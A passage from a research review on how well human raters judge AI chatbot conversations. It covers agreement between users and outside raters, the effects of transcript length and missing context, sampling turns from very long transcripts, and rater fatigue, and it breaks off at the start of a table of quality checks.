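On overall quality, a crowdworker agreed with the user almost as well as with another crowdworker. Most of the disagreement between a reader and the user therefore seems to be the same noise found between any two readers. The developers agreed better with one another, and somewhat better with the users, than the crowdworkers did, as expected if their scores were less noisy. But their 0.61 comes from only 25 conversations, and the three developers worked on the same project, so they may have shared ideas about what makes a good chatbot.

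The developers also saw bigger differences between the bots. Finch and colleagues measured these with Cohen's d, the difference between two bots' mean scores divided by the spread of the scores. For grammar, the average d was 1.10 for the developers and 0.43 to 0.58 for the other groups. For overall quality, the groups were closer, at 0.43 for the developers and 0.36 to 0.39 for the others. Finch and colleagues suspect that the developers gave more extreme scores when they disagreed with other groups. More consistent scoring would also raise d, because noise increases the spread. Either way, they advise against using developers to find out what ordinary people think of a bot.

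Contradictions are an exception. The users' consistency scores barely separated the bots (0.13), while the three outside groups' scores separated them by 0.31 to 0.39. People may miss contradictions while they are talking, or may not mind them much.

Finch and colleagues also describe earlier comparisons. Finch and Choi found in 2020 that experts and non-experts did not agree when they scored the quality of conversations. Higashinaka and colleagues found in 2021 that experts were more consistent than non-experts at labelling errors in single messages, but did not check whether the two groups labelled the same errors. Two studies from 2018 examined the Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition. In one, average ratings from users and from Amazon employees correlated at 0.93 across 15 bots. The other reported low agreement between employees and users, without giving figures. Both results can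 be true if averaging produced the high correlation in the first study, as it produced the stability of Ji and colleagues' rankings.

Averaging can also make up for some lack of expertise. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), a study of discussions between people, experts agreed with one another more than crowdworkers did (kappa 0.58 against 0.36). But the crowdworkers' majority vote agreed with the experts more than individual crowdworkers agreed with each other. A majority vote would not help with the tram, because none of the crowdworkers knows the relevant fact.

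### Can a reader tell what the user felt?

Sometimes outside raters are asked for the user's opinion instead of their own. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) collected 314 conversations of about 20 messages each with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The users rated all of them, and three outside raters each scored 96 of them as if they were the user. The outside raters' alpha was below 0.25 on every question.

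One user, excited about moving house, gave a conversation with a chatbot 1 out of 5 for preference, while the outside raters averaged 3.67. The user and the outside raters all gave the chatbot about 4 for empathy, so they seem to have agreed that it was kind but disagreed about whether the user enjoyed talking to it. The user also rated the chatbot's style as nothing like their own (1), while the outside raters gave it an average of 3.67 for similarity. Across the dataset, users' preferences correlated strongly with their own ratings of stylistic similarity (0.75 in emotional conversations and 0.67 in factual ones) but only weakly with outside raters' ratings of it. A halo effect may explain part of the stronger correlation, since the same person gave both ratings.

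Readers do better with single replies. For *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), eight people pursued set goals with Amazon's Alexa. For half of the goals they rated each reply, and for the other half they rated the interaction so far. The average rating from outside readers correlated with the user's at 0.76 for single replies, but only at 0.36 for the interaction so far. The readers' agreement with one another also fell, from 0.94 to 0.26. (*Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), a later report of the study, gives 0.32 and 0.20 for the interaction so far.)

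Noise among the readers explains only part of that drop. If one reader's reliability is 0.26, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.51 for the average of three. That average could still correlate with the user's rating at up to √0.51, or 0.72, twice what the study found. The rest of the gap must come from noise in the users' own ratings or from things the readers could not see. The two kinds of rating also had different goals, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair.

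Outside raters often can't tell what the user wanted. In a small pilot for *AttuneBench*, three outside raters tried to predict users' answers about seven emotional conversations. They got 74% to 81% of the yes/no questions right, but only 50% to 72% of the choices between two replies, where guessing would get 50%. They did worst when picking the user's goals, such as getting advice or venting, from a list. Their choices overlapped with the user's by only 7% to 19%, though the overlap may be low just because they ticked too few boxes.

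One of these raters had been the user in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, this person gave a different rating of how well the assistant had suited them. This is a single case, but it suggests that users' ratings are noisy too.

Treating a reader's opinion as the user's can produce an automatic rater that doesn't measure user satisfaction. *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)* (2024) describes a rater for phone calls about bus times, which researchers built from the scores of three outside annotators. Its ratings correlated highly with the annotators' scores but not with the callers' own satisfaction. A dataset's name may not show who did the rating. In *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), 40 hired annotators supplied the labels for user satisfaction.

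### When disagreement is a matter of taste

Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, asked 51 people to bring their own questions to human helpers who acted as a search assistant. Outside annotators later rated the same conversations and discussed them until they reached a consensus. Their ratings matched the users' to some extent, but considerable differences remained. The users and annotators may both have been right, since a short answer can satisfy one person and disappoint another who wanted detail. More discussion among the annotators could not have resolved such a difference, because the users took no part in it.

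*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that such differences are stable. In the study, 115 people used AI assistants to plan meals, gifts, trips and courses of study, and rated 8,060 replies from 1 to 5. The researchers then tested how well automatic judges could predict these ratings. The best judge with no information about the user scored 0.20 on weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more than small ones. A judge that had a profile of the user and a summary of their ratings on other kinds of task scored 0.36.

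This result is about automatic judges, and human readers might not benefit as much. But it suggests that people carry rating habits from one task to another. Some of these habits probably reflect leniency rather than taste. Copying the score that the same user gave a similar turn in another task reached 0.30, which beats every judge that read the reply without knowing the user. Each person rated only their own conversations, so the data can't show how two users would rate the same reply.

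The repeat ratings that researchers so rarely collect would show how much of the disagreement is noise. Let C be the variance that comes from the conversations, L from leniency, T from taste (one person's liking for particular conversations) and N from noise. Then

Agreement between two raters = C / (C + L + T + N)

Agreement of one rater with themselves = (C + L + T) / (C + L + T + N)

Suppose the first figure is 0.30. If the second is 0.80, half of the variance comes from stable differences between people and a fifth is noise. If the second is 0.35, nearly all the disagreement is noise. Each rater's average score would also help separate leniency from taste. Müller and colleagues suggest that low agreement among crowdworkers often reflects real differences in perception, but their raters scored each conversation only once, so they can't test this with their data.

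If taste accounts for much of the variance, a conversation has no single correct score, and researchers have to decide whose opinion they want to measure. To estimate the average opinion of all users, they need enough raters who resemble those users. But a long reply that half the users rate 5 and half rate 1 gets the same average as a reply that everyone rates 3, even though the disagreement is a reason to let users choose shorter answers. Researchers who care about such splits should report the share of users who were satisfied. If they want one particular user's opinion, adding other raters won't help much.

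### What does direct feedback change?

Training can make raters more alike, which helps when they are applying a rule but hurts when the aim is to measure taste. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) is the longest recent comparison of feedback methods, but it is about writing conversations. Over about a year, two groups of annotators questioned an AI assistant and corrected its answers against source documents. Seven annotators worked for the same company as the researchers and could message or call them. Another 40 worked for an outside firm and sent all their questions, and received all their feedback, through an intermediary.

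In a pilot, the two groups produced similar work. The internal group averaged 3.7 exchanges (a question and its answer) and 1.5 corrected answers per conversation, and the external group averaged 4.0 and 1.1. After feedback on the pilot, the internal group averaged 7.6 exchanges and 7.0 corrections, while the external group averaged only 4.2 and 3.0. Reviewers accepted 87% of the internal group's conversations and 69% of the external group's, even though the outside firm had already rejected 309 of its 800 conversations.

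Direct feedback may not be the only reason the internal group did better. The internal group was paid by the hour, while the external group was paid per accepted conversation, which rewards speed. Most of the internal annotators also had far more experience. The internal annotators were the reviewers too, so they may have favored their own group's way of working. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled study.

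It is unclear how much of this applies to rating, because the number of corrections measures the effort that went into writing, and the study did not test whether annotators agreed in their judgments. Being able to ask questions probably helps raters too. The internal annotators had already raised many of the problems in the external group's work, and their questions helped the researchers improve the instructions for everyone. If a rater had been able to ask what to do with a conversation that only says "Hi", the question would have exposed the missing rule in Hicke and Tomlinson's labels.

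Some studies have given raters feedback on their judging. *SNaC* (2022) had crowdworkers mark coherence errors in two book summaries each, compared their marks with those of experts, and sent each worker individual feedback and a fully marked summary to study. In the pilots for *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022), annotators said practice rounds helped them understand the task. Such training makes sense when raters have a definition to learn. But if the question is which conversation people prefer, correcting raters towards an expert's answer replaces their preferences with the expert's.

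### Choosing a rater for the question

The best way to find out whether a user was satisfied is to ask them soon after the conversation. Feedback buttons yield very little data. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found 65 explicit dislikes in about 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant, or 0.16%. The user's next message gives only weak clues. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic detectors on messages that followed ChatGPT replies, some of which the users had marked as unsatisfying. The best detector scored 33 on a scale where guessing scores about 18 and perfect detection scores 100. A reply like "SHORTER" plainly shows dissatisfaction, but a user who changes the subject may have got what they needed.

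If the user can't be asked, outside readers should be able to say they don't know. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of programmers' conversations with AI, instructed annotators to choose "Cannot Judge" if they had no definite answer after about three minutes. This loses some labels, but fewer of the remaining ones are guesses about what the user felt.

Outside readers are better placed to check whether the assistant followed an instruction than a user who may not have noticed the mistake. A few crowdworkers with a clear rule may be enough for this. Judging whether medical advice is safe takes medical knowledge. Experience in the relevant job may also help raters diagnose faults. In *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2021), three experienced customer service agents labelled 1,051 conversations with service bots and reached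 a kappa of 0.68, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

For the trip-planning conversation, a developer may want to know whether the user was happy and whether the father could follow the plan. This takes separate scores from two raters, the user and an accessibility expert. If the user gives it a 5 and the expert gives it a 2, the developer can't answer either question from the average of 3.5.

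## Does judgment get worse as transcripts get longer?

The trip-planning conversation has nine turns and takes a minute or two to read, but other conversations have hundreds of turns. There is surprisingly little evidence that people judge these longer conversations less well, even though it seems obvious that they would. This is partly because long transcripts differ from short ones in several ways at once, which makes the effect of length hard to isolate.

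A longer transcript has more text, so a rater with only ten minutes must read faster or skip parts. The rater usually has to remember more facts, such as the user's budget or an allergy. The assistant also has more chances to make a mistake. And people often have long conversations because the task is hard, so the rater may have to judge help with a tax return rather than a suggestion for where to watch the sunset. These problems need different remedies. A list of the user's requirements would help a rater who forgets them, but not one who doesn't understand tax.

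Longer conversations have more replies that could contain a fault, which can make agreement look better even when raters are no more accurate. Suppose each reply has a 2% chance of containing a fault, and two raters each correctly judge 95% of transcripts with a fault and 95% of those without one, with independent errors. If conversations have five replies, about 10% of them contain a fault and the raters' kappa is 0.60. If they have 25 replies, about 40% contain a fault and kappa is 0.80. If the raters' accuracy fell to 89% on the longer conversations, their errors would more than double, but kappa would still be 0.60.

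### What would an experiment have to hold fixed?

To test the effect of extra text alone, researchers could keep the important turns of the trip-planning conversation word for word and add harmless exchanges about restaurants and museums. That would give versions of, say, 9, 49 and 199 turns, each with one fault in a known place. Raters would get a version at random and answer the same question about it. The added exchanges would have to be free of mistakes and new requirements, or there would also be more chances for error and more to remember. Each rater should also read the test transcript at the same point in a session, since someone who has already read several long ones may be tired.

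Varying the position of the padding would separate the effect of forgetting from the effect of volume. Padding between turn 1 and the church tower means the rater has to remember the stairs for longer. If the padding comes after the tower instead, the rater has just as much to read but can spot the problem early.

Measuring the effect of length also requires asking people the same question about short and long transcripts. The comparison in *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* doesn't meet this requirement, because judging a single reply and judging the interaction so far are different questions.

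No published experiment seems to randomize the length of whole conversations in this way, and no preference dataset with several raters per pair seems to report agreement over a wide range of lengths. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models, but each of the 80 test questions had only one follow-up. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reanalyses these votes and reports a raw agreement of 0.83 between human judges and an alpha of 0.48, but doesn't break either figure down by length. *InterMT* has longer conversations but reports agreement by the quality rated, not by length.

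The closest thing to a comparison is in *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Undergraduates checked whether the test material was scientifically sound and realistic. Doctoral students and crowdworkers checked whether it matched its assigned type of risk, such as a tutor doing the student's thinking. All three groups judged single student questions and dialogues with five to eight student questions. Agreement was lower for the dialogues in all nine combinations of group and subject, but only by 0.03 to 0.06 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters. Among crowdworkers judging mathematics, for example, kappa was 0.73 for single questions and 0.67 for dialogues.

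Even this small gap may have little to do with length. In the dialogues, the student starts with a legitimate problem and gradually pushes the tutor towards bad teaching, whereas in the single questions the student pushes immediately. Hazra and colleagues think the raters disagreed because they couldn't tell when the risk began. The undergraduates also spent less than half as much time per student question on the dialogues, taking about 6 minutes over a dialogue and 2.5 minutes over a single question. They may have been skimming, or the later questions may have needed less thought because the topic was already familiar.

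### Judging a reply with and without its history

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, ran a controlled experiment on a narrower question, how much of the earlier conversation a rater needs to judge one reply. They took 40 dialogues from ReDial, the film recommendation collection that Müller and colleagues also used, and chose one of the recommender's replies from each. Every condition used the same replies. Some raters saw only the current exchange, some also saw the three messages before it, and some saw the seven before it, which the researchers treat as the full context.

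Three crowdworkers judged each reply in each condition. In one task, they judged whether the recommended film was relevant to the user's request. In the other, they rated the reply's usefulness on a three-point scale and also saw the user's next message, because a film can fit the request and still not appeal to the user. As an attention check, workers had to count the messages and name the last film mentioned in the reply. The researchers rejected 10% of the work and collected it again.

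In a second phase, they replaced the history with something shorter. The table gives the average kappa between raters for both phases.

| What raters saw besides the current exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier messages | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's own first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
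| A statement by GPT-4 of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Raters agreed more about relevance when they saw more of the conversation. Users in these dialogues usually say what they want near the start, so a rater who sees only the current exchange may have to guess what the user wants. Raters without context rated more replies as relevant, and more as useful, than the other raters did. Siro and colleagues suggest that these raters had no evidence for marking a reply down.

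Raters agreed slightly more about usefulness when they saw three earlier messages, but less when they saw seven. The user's next message shows how the user reacted to the recommendation, so raters have a basis for agreement even without any history. The full history can complicate that reaction. Sometimes the recommender suggested a film that the user had already mentioned or seen, and the user then said they would watch it. This looked like a success to a rater who saw only the reaction, but a rater who knew the history had to decide whether a repeated suggestion was useful.

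Turn 6 of the trip-planning conversation would cause the same trouble. Three raters who saw only turns 5 to 7 would probably agree that the church tower was a useful suggestion, since the user moves on without complaint. If they also saw turn 1, some would mark the suggestion down because of the stairs, while others would go by the user's reaction. Knowing about the problem would therefore lower their kappa.

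The amount of text probably doesn't explain the drop. The messages averaged 14 words, so the full context added about 100 words and a whole dialogue had about 150. Many single replies from current assistants are longer than that. The experiment shows how raters judge when they lack information or get conflicting information, but its dialogues were too short for raters to lose track.

The rise of 0.17 in kappa for relevance and the drop of 0.12 for usefulness may also be due to chance. With 40 dialogues and three raters, a kappa of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.1 (if the two answers are about equally common). Siro and colleagues tested whether each kappa differed from zero, but not whether the kappas differed from one another.

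The labels themselves also changed with the amount of history raters saw. Relevance labels from raters with no history matched those from raters with the full history for 61% of the dialogues. Usefulness labels matched for only 15%, while labels spread evenly and at random over three options would match 33% of the time. Yet raters within each of those two conditions agreed fairly well, with kappas of 0.64 and 0.56. As with Lee and colleagues' groups, the kappa within one set of raters did not reveal its disagreement with the other set.

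### Can something shorter replace the history?

Raters agreed most when they saw the user's first request in place of the full history. A simple program found and copied this request by searching for phrases such as "looking for" and "recommend me". Agreement was lower with the versions GPT-4 wrote, even though the researchers discarded and regenerated 15 summaries that left out too many of the films. Raters commented that the summaries did not convey the user's emotions. Siro and colleagues write that shorter context reduced annotation time, but they publish no timings.

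Here too, high agreement doesn't show which labels were right. Raters who saw the first request agreed with one another most about usefulness, but the labels from raters who saw a summary were more consistent with those from the other conditions. The researchers had no ratings from the actual users to check the labels against. Showing raters the first request also works unusually well in ReDial, because users tend to keep the same preference throughout. It would work for the trip-planning conversation too, where the user mentions the stairs in turn 1. If the user had first mentioned them in turn 3, a rater who saw only the first request would have had no reason to object to the tower.

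A shorter format also helped in *Enhancing the Preference Extractor in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), where the researchers could check whether answers were correct. Four annotators extracted users' preferences from 288 dialogues with the full context, and from data in a shorter format the researchers had designed. With the shorter format, they got 84% of the answers exactly right instead of 73%, and took 2.9 hours instead of 4.1. But these annotators were looking for something specific, so the researchers could safely leave out unrelated text. It is harder to shorten a transcript for a rater who is looking for mistakes, because nobody knows in advance which passages matter.

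Other researchers have shortened the material without testing how this affects the ratings. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) compares dialogues with human and AI tutors. In internal tests, people took much longer to choose between long dialogues and had to keep going back and forth. The researchers therefore cut every dialogue to five turns, although some had as many as 60. They reasoned that the first few turns usually set the tone. Five turns may be enough to judge a tutor's tone, but they may not show whether the student ever understood the problem. Some of the shortened dialogues had too little in them to judge, so the researchers let raters call a tie.

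*CIG* (2026), a study of group deliberation, gave raters a summary of the earlier discussion and the three preceding messages. It reports moderate to high agreement but had no comparison group of raters who saw the full transcript. The researchers also dropped 10 of their 88 raters for agreeing too little with the others, which would have raised agreement regardless of what the raters had read.

### Agreement on long agent runs

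People can agree closely about a long record when the question has a clear answer. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that carry out tasks on a desktop computer, such as ordering trophies or emailing a colleague. The runs in the test set average about 60 steps. Graduate students in AI read the instructions, the full record of actions and the screenshots, and marked each item on a checklist as pass or fail. A run counted as complete only if it passed every item. For three of the six agents, a second annotator independently labelled 30% of the runs.

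| Agent | Raw agreement on completion | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97.7% | 0.88 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 89.2% | 0.77 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 98.6% | 0.86 |

Most of these runs failed, which makes high raw agreement easier to reach. But the published F1 scores imply that when one annotator passed a run, the other also passed it 85% to 89% of the time.

The checklist probably explains much of this result, because annotators who use it know what to look for and can often find the answer near the end. Hu and colleagues labelled 602 failures in which the error became evident during the run, and in 60% of them it first became evident at the final step. In one case, an agent read a document listing ten award categories, counted nine, and ordered nine trophies. An annotator who knows that the right number is ten can see the failure in the order without remembering the earlier steps. Finding the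 step that caused a failure is harder, since the median delay before the error became evident was 17 steps.

These results may not carry over to better agents. The three agents with double labels were the weakest of the six, and some of their failures were obvious. One clicked on the same spot more than sixty times without placing an order. Agreement was lowest for EvoCUA-32B, the most successful of the three. Its more even mix of passes and fails should have raised kappa if annotators had judged all three agents equally accurately, so its runs were probably harder to judge. Stronger agents may get everything right except one detail, and annotators could more easily disagree about such failures.

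### Reading only part of the transcript

Some conversations are too long to read in full. For *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) used language models to write 100 conversations for testing AI memory. The longest have about 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, one of these would take about 13 forty-hour weeks to read.

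Tavakoli and colleagues considered it impractical for people to read these conversations in full to check their quality. Instead, they told two raters to read 25 turns at the start, 25 in the middle and 25 near the end, plus several random turns in between. The raters scored coherence, realism and depth from 1 to 5. The table shows how much of an average conversation the three blocks cover, using the benchmark's count of turns, which is lower than its count of messages.

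| Conversation size | Average turns | Share in the three blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 107 | 70% |
| 500,000 tokens | 416 | 18% |
| 1 million tokens | 842 | 9% |
| 10 million tokens | 7,757 | 1% |

On a set of 20 conversations, the raters reached kappas of 0.70 to 0.78. But they read largely the same passages, so if the rest of a conversation contained a contradiction, both would have missed it without lowering their agreement. The longest conversations also scored higher than the shortest, averaging 4.8 versus 4.4 across the three qualities, even though the raters read the smallest share of them. The longest conversations may have been better, but Siro's raters also rated more generously when they saw less, so the higher scores could be partly because the raters missed problems in the passages they didn't read.

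Sampling works well for problems that occur throughout a conversation. If a fifth of the turns in a 200-turn transcript are badly written, a random sample of 50 turns will usually estimate that share to within ten percentage points.

It works badly for a single fault. If a rater reads n of N turns at random, the chance of missing one faulty turn is

P(miss) = 1 − n/N

A rater who reads 50 randomly chosen turns out of 200 has a 75% chance of missing a fault that appears in only one turn. To have a 90% chance of seeing it, the rater would have to read 180 turns. If two turns contain faults, the chance of missing both drops to (150/200) × (149/199), or 56%. The chance of missing all of them is 23% with five such turns and 5% with ten.

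These figures assume that a rater who reads a faulty turn will recognize the fault. But recognizing a contradiction or a forgotten instruction requires reading two turns, and a random sample of 50 turns from 200 includes both only 6% of the time (50/200 × 49/199). A rater who reads the church tower suggestion without having read about the stairs is unlikely to see anything wrong with it. Always reading the opening, as Tavakoli's raters did, helps if the instruction is there.

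Adding a second rater helps only if that person reads different turns. If two raters each read their own random 50 turns, the chance of missing a single fault falls from 75% with one rater to 56%. But in 37.5% of faulty transcripts, only one of them will see the fault, so they will disagree even if both correctly judge what they read. If both read the same 50 turns and judge them correctly, they will always agree but still miss 75% of faults.

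## Do raters tire, and does it show in their labels?

A rater who reads every turn of a long transcript can still miss a fault through inattention. If their attention fades as they read, they will miss faults near the end of a transcript, even the first one of the day. If tiredness builds up over the day, they will miss more faults in afternoon transcripts, wherever those faults appear. Over a project lasting weeks, raters may also get bored or gradually change how they apply the rules.

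To separate these effects, researchers could plant the same mistake early or late in a transcript and show raters that transcript early or late in a session. The mistake should be one that raters can spot within a single reply, such as a wrong sum. The church tower mistake wouldn't work, because moving it further from turn 1 would also require raters to remember the stairs for longer.

Psychologists call the loss of attention during a long watch the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s with a task modelled on radar work. People watched a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and reported the rare jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour. Faults in good conversations are also rare, and nothing alerts a rater who misses one. But the decrement may be smaller for raters, because they can slow down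 and reread, which Mackworth's observers couldn't do with the pointer.

People may also stop trying hard before they are tired. In the 1950s Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for settling on an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Jon Krosnick applied the idea to surveys in 1991, arguing that people satisfice more when a question is difficult or they have little motivation. For example, they may choose the first acceptable answer or give a whole list of items the same rating.

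Rushing could explain part of the halo effect that Müller and colleagues reported, because a rater who rushes could give nearly the same score to all 18 statements. Their median rater worked for only about 23 minutes, which is hardly long enough to get tired.

### Longer runs and falling agreement

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, tracked how labels changed over a whole project. Three students, all native Setswana speakers, sorted 3,565 tweets into five categories, including positive, negative and neutral. They discussed their disagreements on 65 practice tweets, then worked through seven batches of 500 between March and May.

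Randolph's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement by assuming that guesses are spread evenly over the categories, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five categories, two students therefore gave the same label about 94% of the time at first and 68% at the end. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the practice round to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, though the rise was consistent for only two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of labelling without much thought.

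But some runs occur by chance. If labels follow one another at random, the average run is

Average run = 1 / (1 − Σpᵢ²)

where pᵢ is the share of labels in category i. The final labels were about 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, which gives an average run of 1.6. The early runs were therefore slightly shorter than this, and the late ones slightly longer. A student who began to call 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average 1.85 even while reading every tweet carefully. The longer runs are therefore weak evidence of autopilot.

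The fall in agreement may not be due to tiredness either. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, but 0.65 for tweets whose labels were more than a day apart. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the last, probably because of coursework and tests. This shift toward longer gaps could account for nearly all of the drop.

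Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who labelled a tweet at the same time had similar energy levels and similar ideas about borderline cases. The students were supposed to work independently, but all three reached the same tweet within the same minute 901 times. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, people who only started together would soon drift apart. They may have been sitting together and discussing the tweets, in which case the early agreement was artificially high. The timestamps are public, so someone could check whether agreement still falls across batches when the time gaps between the students' labels are similar.

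The students also got faster, from about 20 seconds per tweet during practice to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But they sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and they spent about the same time on each tweet whether or not they agreed about it.

Even if these students did tire, the result may not carry over to transcripts. Labelling a tweet takes seconds and requires no memory of an earlier turn, while labelling a transcript involves more reading and less repetition. Run lengths would also be much less informative, because a session of 20 transcripts would contain only about 12 runs, compared with roughly 300 in a batch of 500 tweets.

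### Scorers on long shifts

Scoring recorded speech or essays is closer to rating transcripts, because examiners judge a longer piece of language against several criteria. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 scorers of a spoken English test on four schedules, which differed in total hours per day and in how long scorers worked without a break. Of the roughly 14,000 recorded answers, 5,446 already had a "true" score, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as consistency.

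Scorers with shorter shifts or sessions were on average more productive, accurate and consistent. The most accurate and consistent group worked a six-hour shift divided into three two-hour sessions. Overall accuracy was high, so scores from long shifts were still usable. But the result is a good reason to divide a day of rating into sessions, though the ideal session length for transcripts may differ.

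A smaller study suggests that tired raters might become more lenient. In *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks* (Mahshanian and Shahnazari, 2020), four experienced teachers each marked 28 essays by English learners in a three-hour session, or about six minutes per essay. Two of the teachers marked the essays in reverse order. The first 16 essays that a teacher marked got lower scores than the last 12, and the last four got the highest scores. The teachers also wrote more comments on the first 12 essays they marked than on the rest.

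These changes fit together, since a teacher who notices fewer mistakes has less to write and less reason to deduct marks. If transcript raters behave the same way, they will overrate conversations they read late in a session. But all the essays were on the same topic and came from students of similar ability, so the teachers may have got used to the mistakes rather than tired. Mahshanian and Shahnazari describe a related effect called syntactic satiation, in which some ungrammatical sentences start to sound acceptable after people judge them repeatedly. A rater who has read thirty replies with the same flattering opening might likewise stop minding it. The study had only four raters, so it can't show how common either effect is.

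Other studies found no decline. Mahshanian and Shahnazari report that in 2011 Drave had three raters score 400-word essays on screen over four hours. The raters said they felt tired, but their scores showed no sign of it. Bendig found in 1955 that tiredness did not affect how reliably students rated their preferences, although the students worked for only 20 minutes.

People can also feel tired and still perform well. In *Test length and cognitive fatigue* (2009), 239 first-year university students each took three versions of a college entrance test, lasting 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 hours. They felt more tired as the hours passed, but their average scores were higher on the longer tests. Because they were taking a test rather than rating other people's work, raters may still do worse when tired. But the result suggests that asking raters how tired they feel can't replace checking their labels.

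*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) cites the objection that most laboratory studies of mood and productivity use mathematical tasks, while real work also involves deciding where to spend time and energy. It assumes the studies' results apply to annotators anyway, because they simply label one item after another. That assumption may be reasonable for tweets, but transcript raters also have to decide what to reread and which faults matter. In *DialFork*, an experiment on detecting faults in conversations, raters' performance did not decline as they worked through their items.

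### Making the work lighter

Raman, Raj Prabhu and Hung changed their procedure for *Perceived Conversation Quality in Spontaneous Interactions* (2022) after people in a pilot got tired of rating longer conversations. Raters watched overhead video of people mingling in groups, with no usable speech. The researchers cut conversations longer than two minutes into one-minute slices and told the three final raters to rate at most three groups a day over two months. They did not test whether these changes improved the ratings. Raters still agreed so little on some slices that the researchers excluded those with a kappa below 0.2 from further analysis.

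Raters can judge whether people seem relaxed together from short slices of a conversation. But if the trip-planning transcript were sliced, a rater might see the part about the church tower without the request about stairs. Limiting how much each rater does per day avoids this problem because raters still see the whole conversation.

Raman and colleagues also gave each rater the slices in a different random order. This helps when comparing AI systems, too. If everyone rates system A's conversations in the morning and system B's in the afternoon, B may win only because raters have become more lenient. Random order keeps tiredness from consistently favouring one system, though it doesn't prevent raters from tiring.

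In *AttuneBench*, the amount of labelling seems to have affected the conversations themselves. Participants chatted with an assistant and then labelled every exchange (a message and its reply) in the same session. For each exchange, they answered at least ten yes/no questions twice, once for what the assistant did and once for what they would have preferred. They also wrote their own ideal reply and made 12 choices between pairs of replies. A six-exchange conversation therefore required at least 192 answers and six written replies. To reduce fatigue, *AttuneBench* used a language model to suggest which of the 36 possible yes/no questions were relevant.

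Participants had to complete at least five exchanges but could continue for as long as they liked. In 162 of the 200 conversations, they stopped after five or six, and the longest had 11. The researchers attribute the short conversations to the labelling. The pay may also have contributed. Participants earned $20 an hour plus $50 for every ten accepted submissions, so shorter conversations brought the bonus sooner. Checking the labels would not reveal this effect, because the longer conversations never took place. One solution would be to have participants label only a few exchanges, chosen at random after the chat, so that talking for longer wouldn't mean more labelling.

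### Could many raters shift together?

Limiting hours may not be enough if the work also changes what people prefer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that raters under sustained strain may start to favour replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. The strain could come from reading prompts about abuse or self-harm, or from earlier work labelling harmful content. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators, and little comes directly from people who compare AI replies.

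Their model shows why adding raters might not solve the problem. Let p₀ be the usual chance that a rater prefers one reply, f the share of judgments that raters make under strain, and δ the amount by which strain changes that chance. The average preference is then

p = p₀ + fδ

If strain affects 20% of judgments and raises the chance of a particular label by 15 percentage points in those judgments, the average chance rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions would estimate the 53% more precisely but would not remove the 3-point error.

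Raters who share working conditions may also give correlated answers, which makes a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. With N raters in groups of n and a correlation ρ within each group, the effective number of independent raters is N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, that is about 48. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters.

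An auditor could test the hypothesis by checking whether preferences drift within a session, especially after many distressing prompts, and whether different raters' preferences change together. If the drift disappears after accounting for the topic, the model version and changes to the instructions, the hypothesis loses support. The audit works best with timestamps and a code identifying each rater, but public datasets don't always include these. A developer who controls the rating process could run a cleaner test by showing the same pairs at the start and end of sessions, so that differences in the material couldn't explain a change in preferences.

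### What different checks catch

Projects often include checks to find careless raters, but each type of check detects only some problems.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction placed in the transcript | Skipping that passage or clicking at random | Forgetting an earlier turn |
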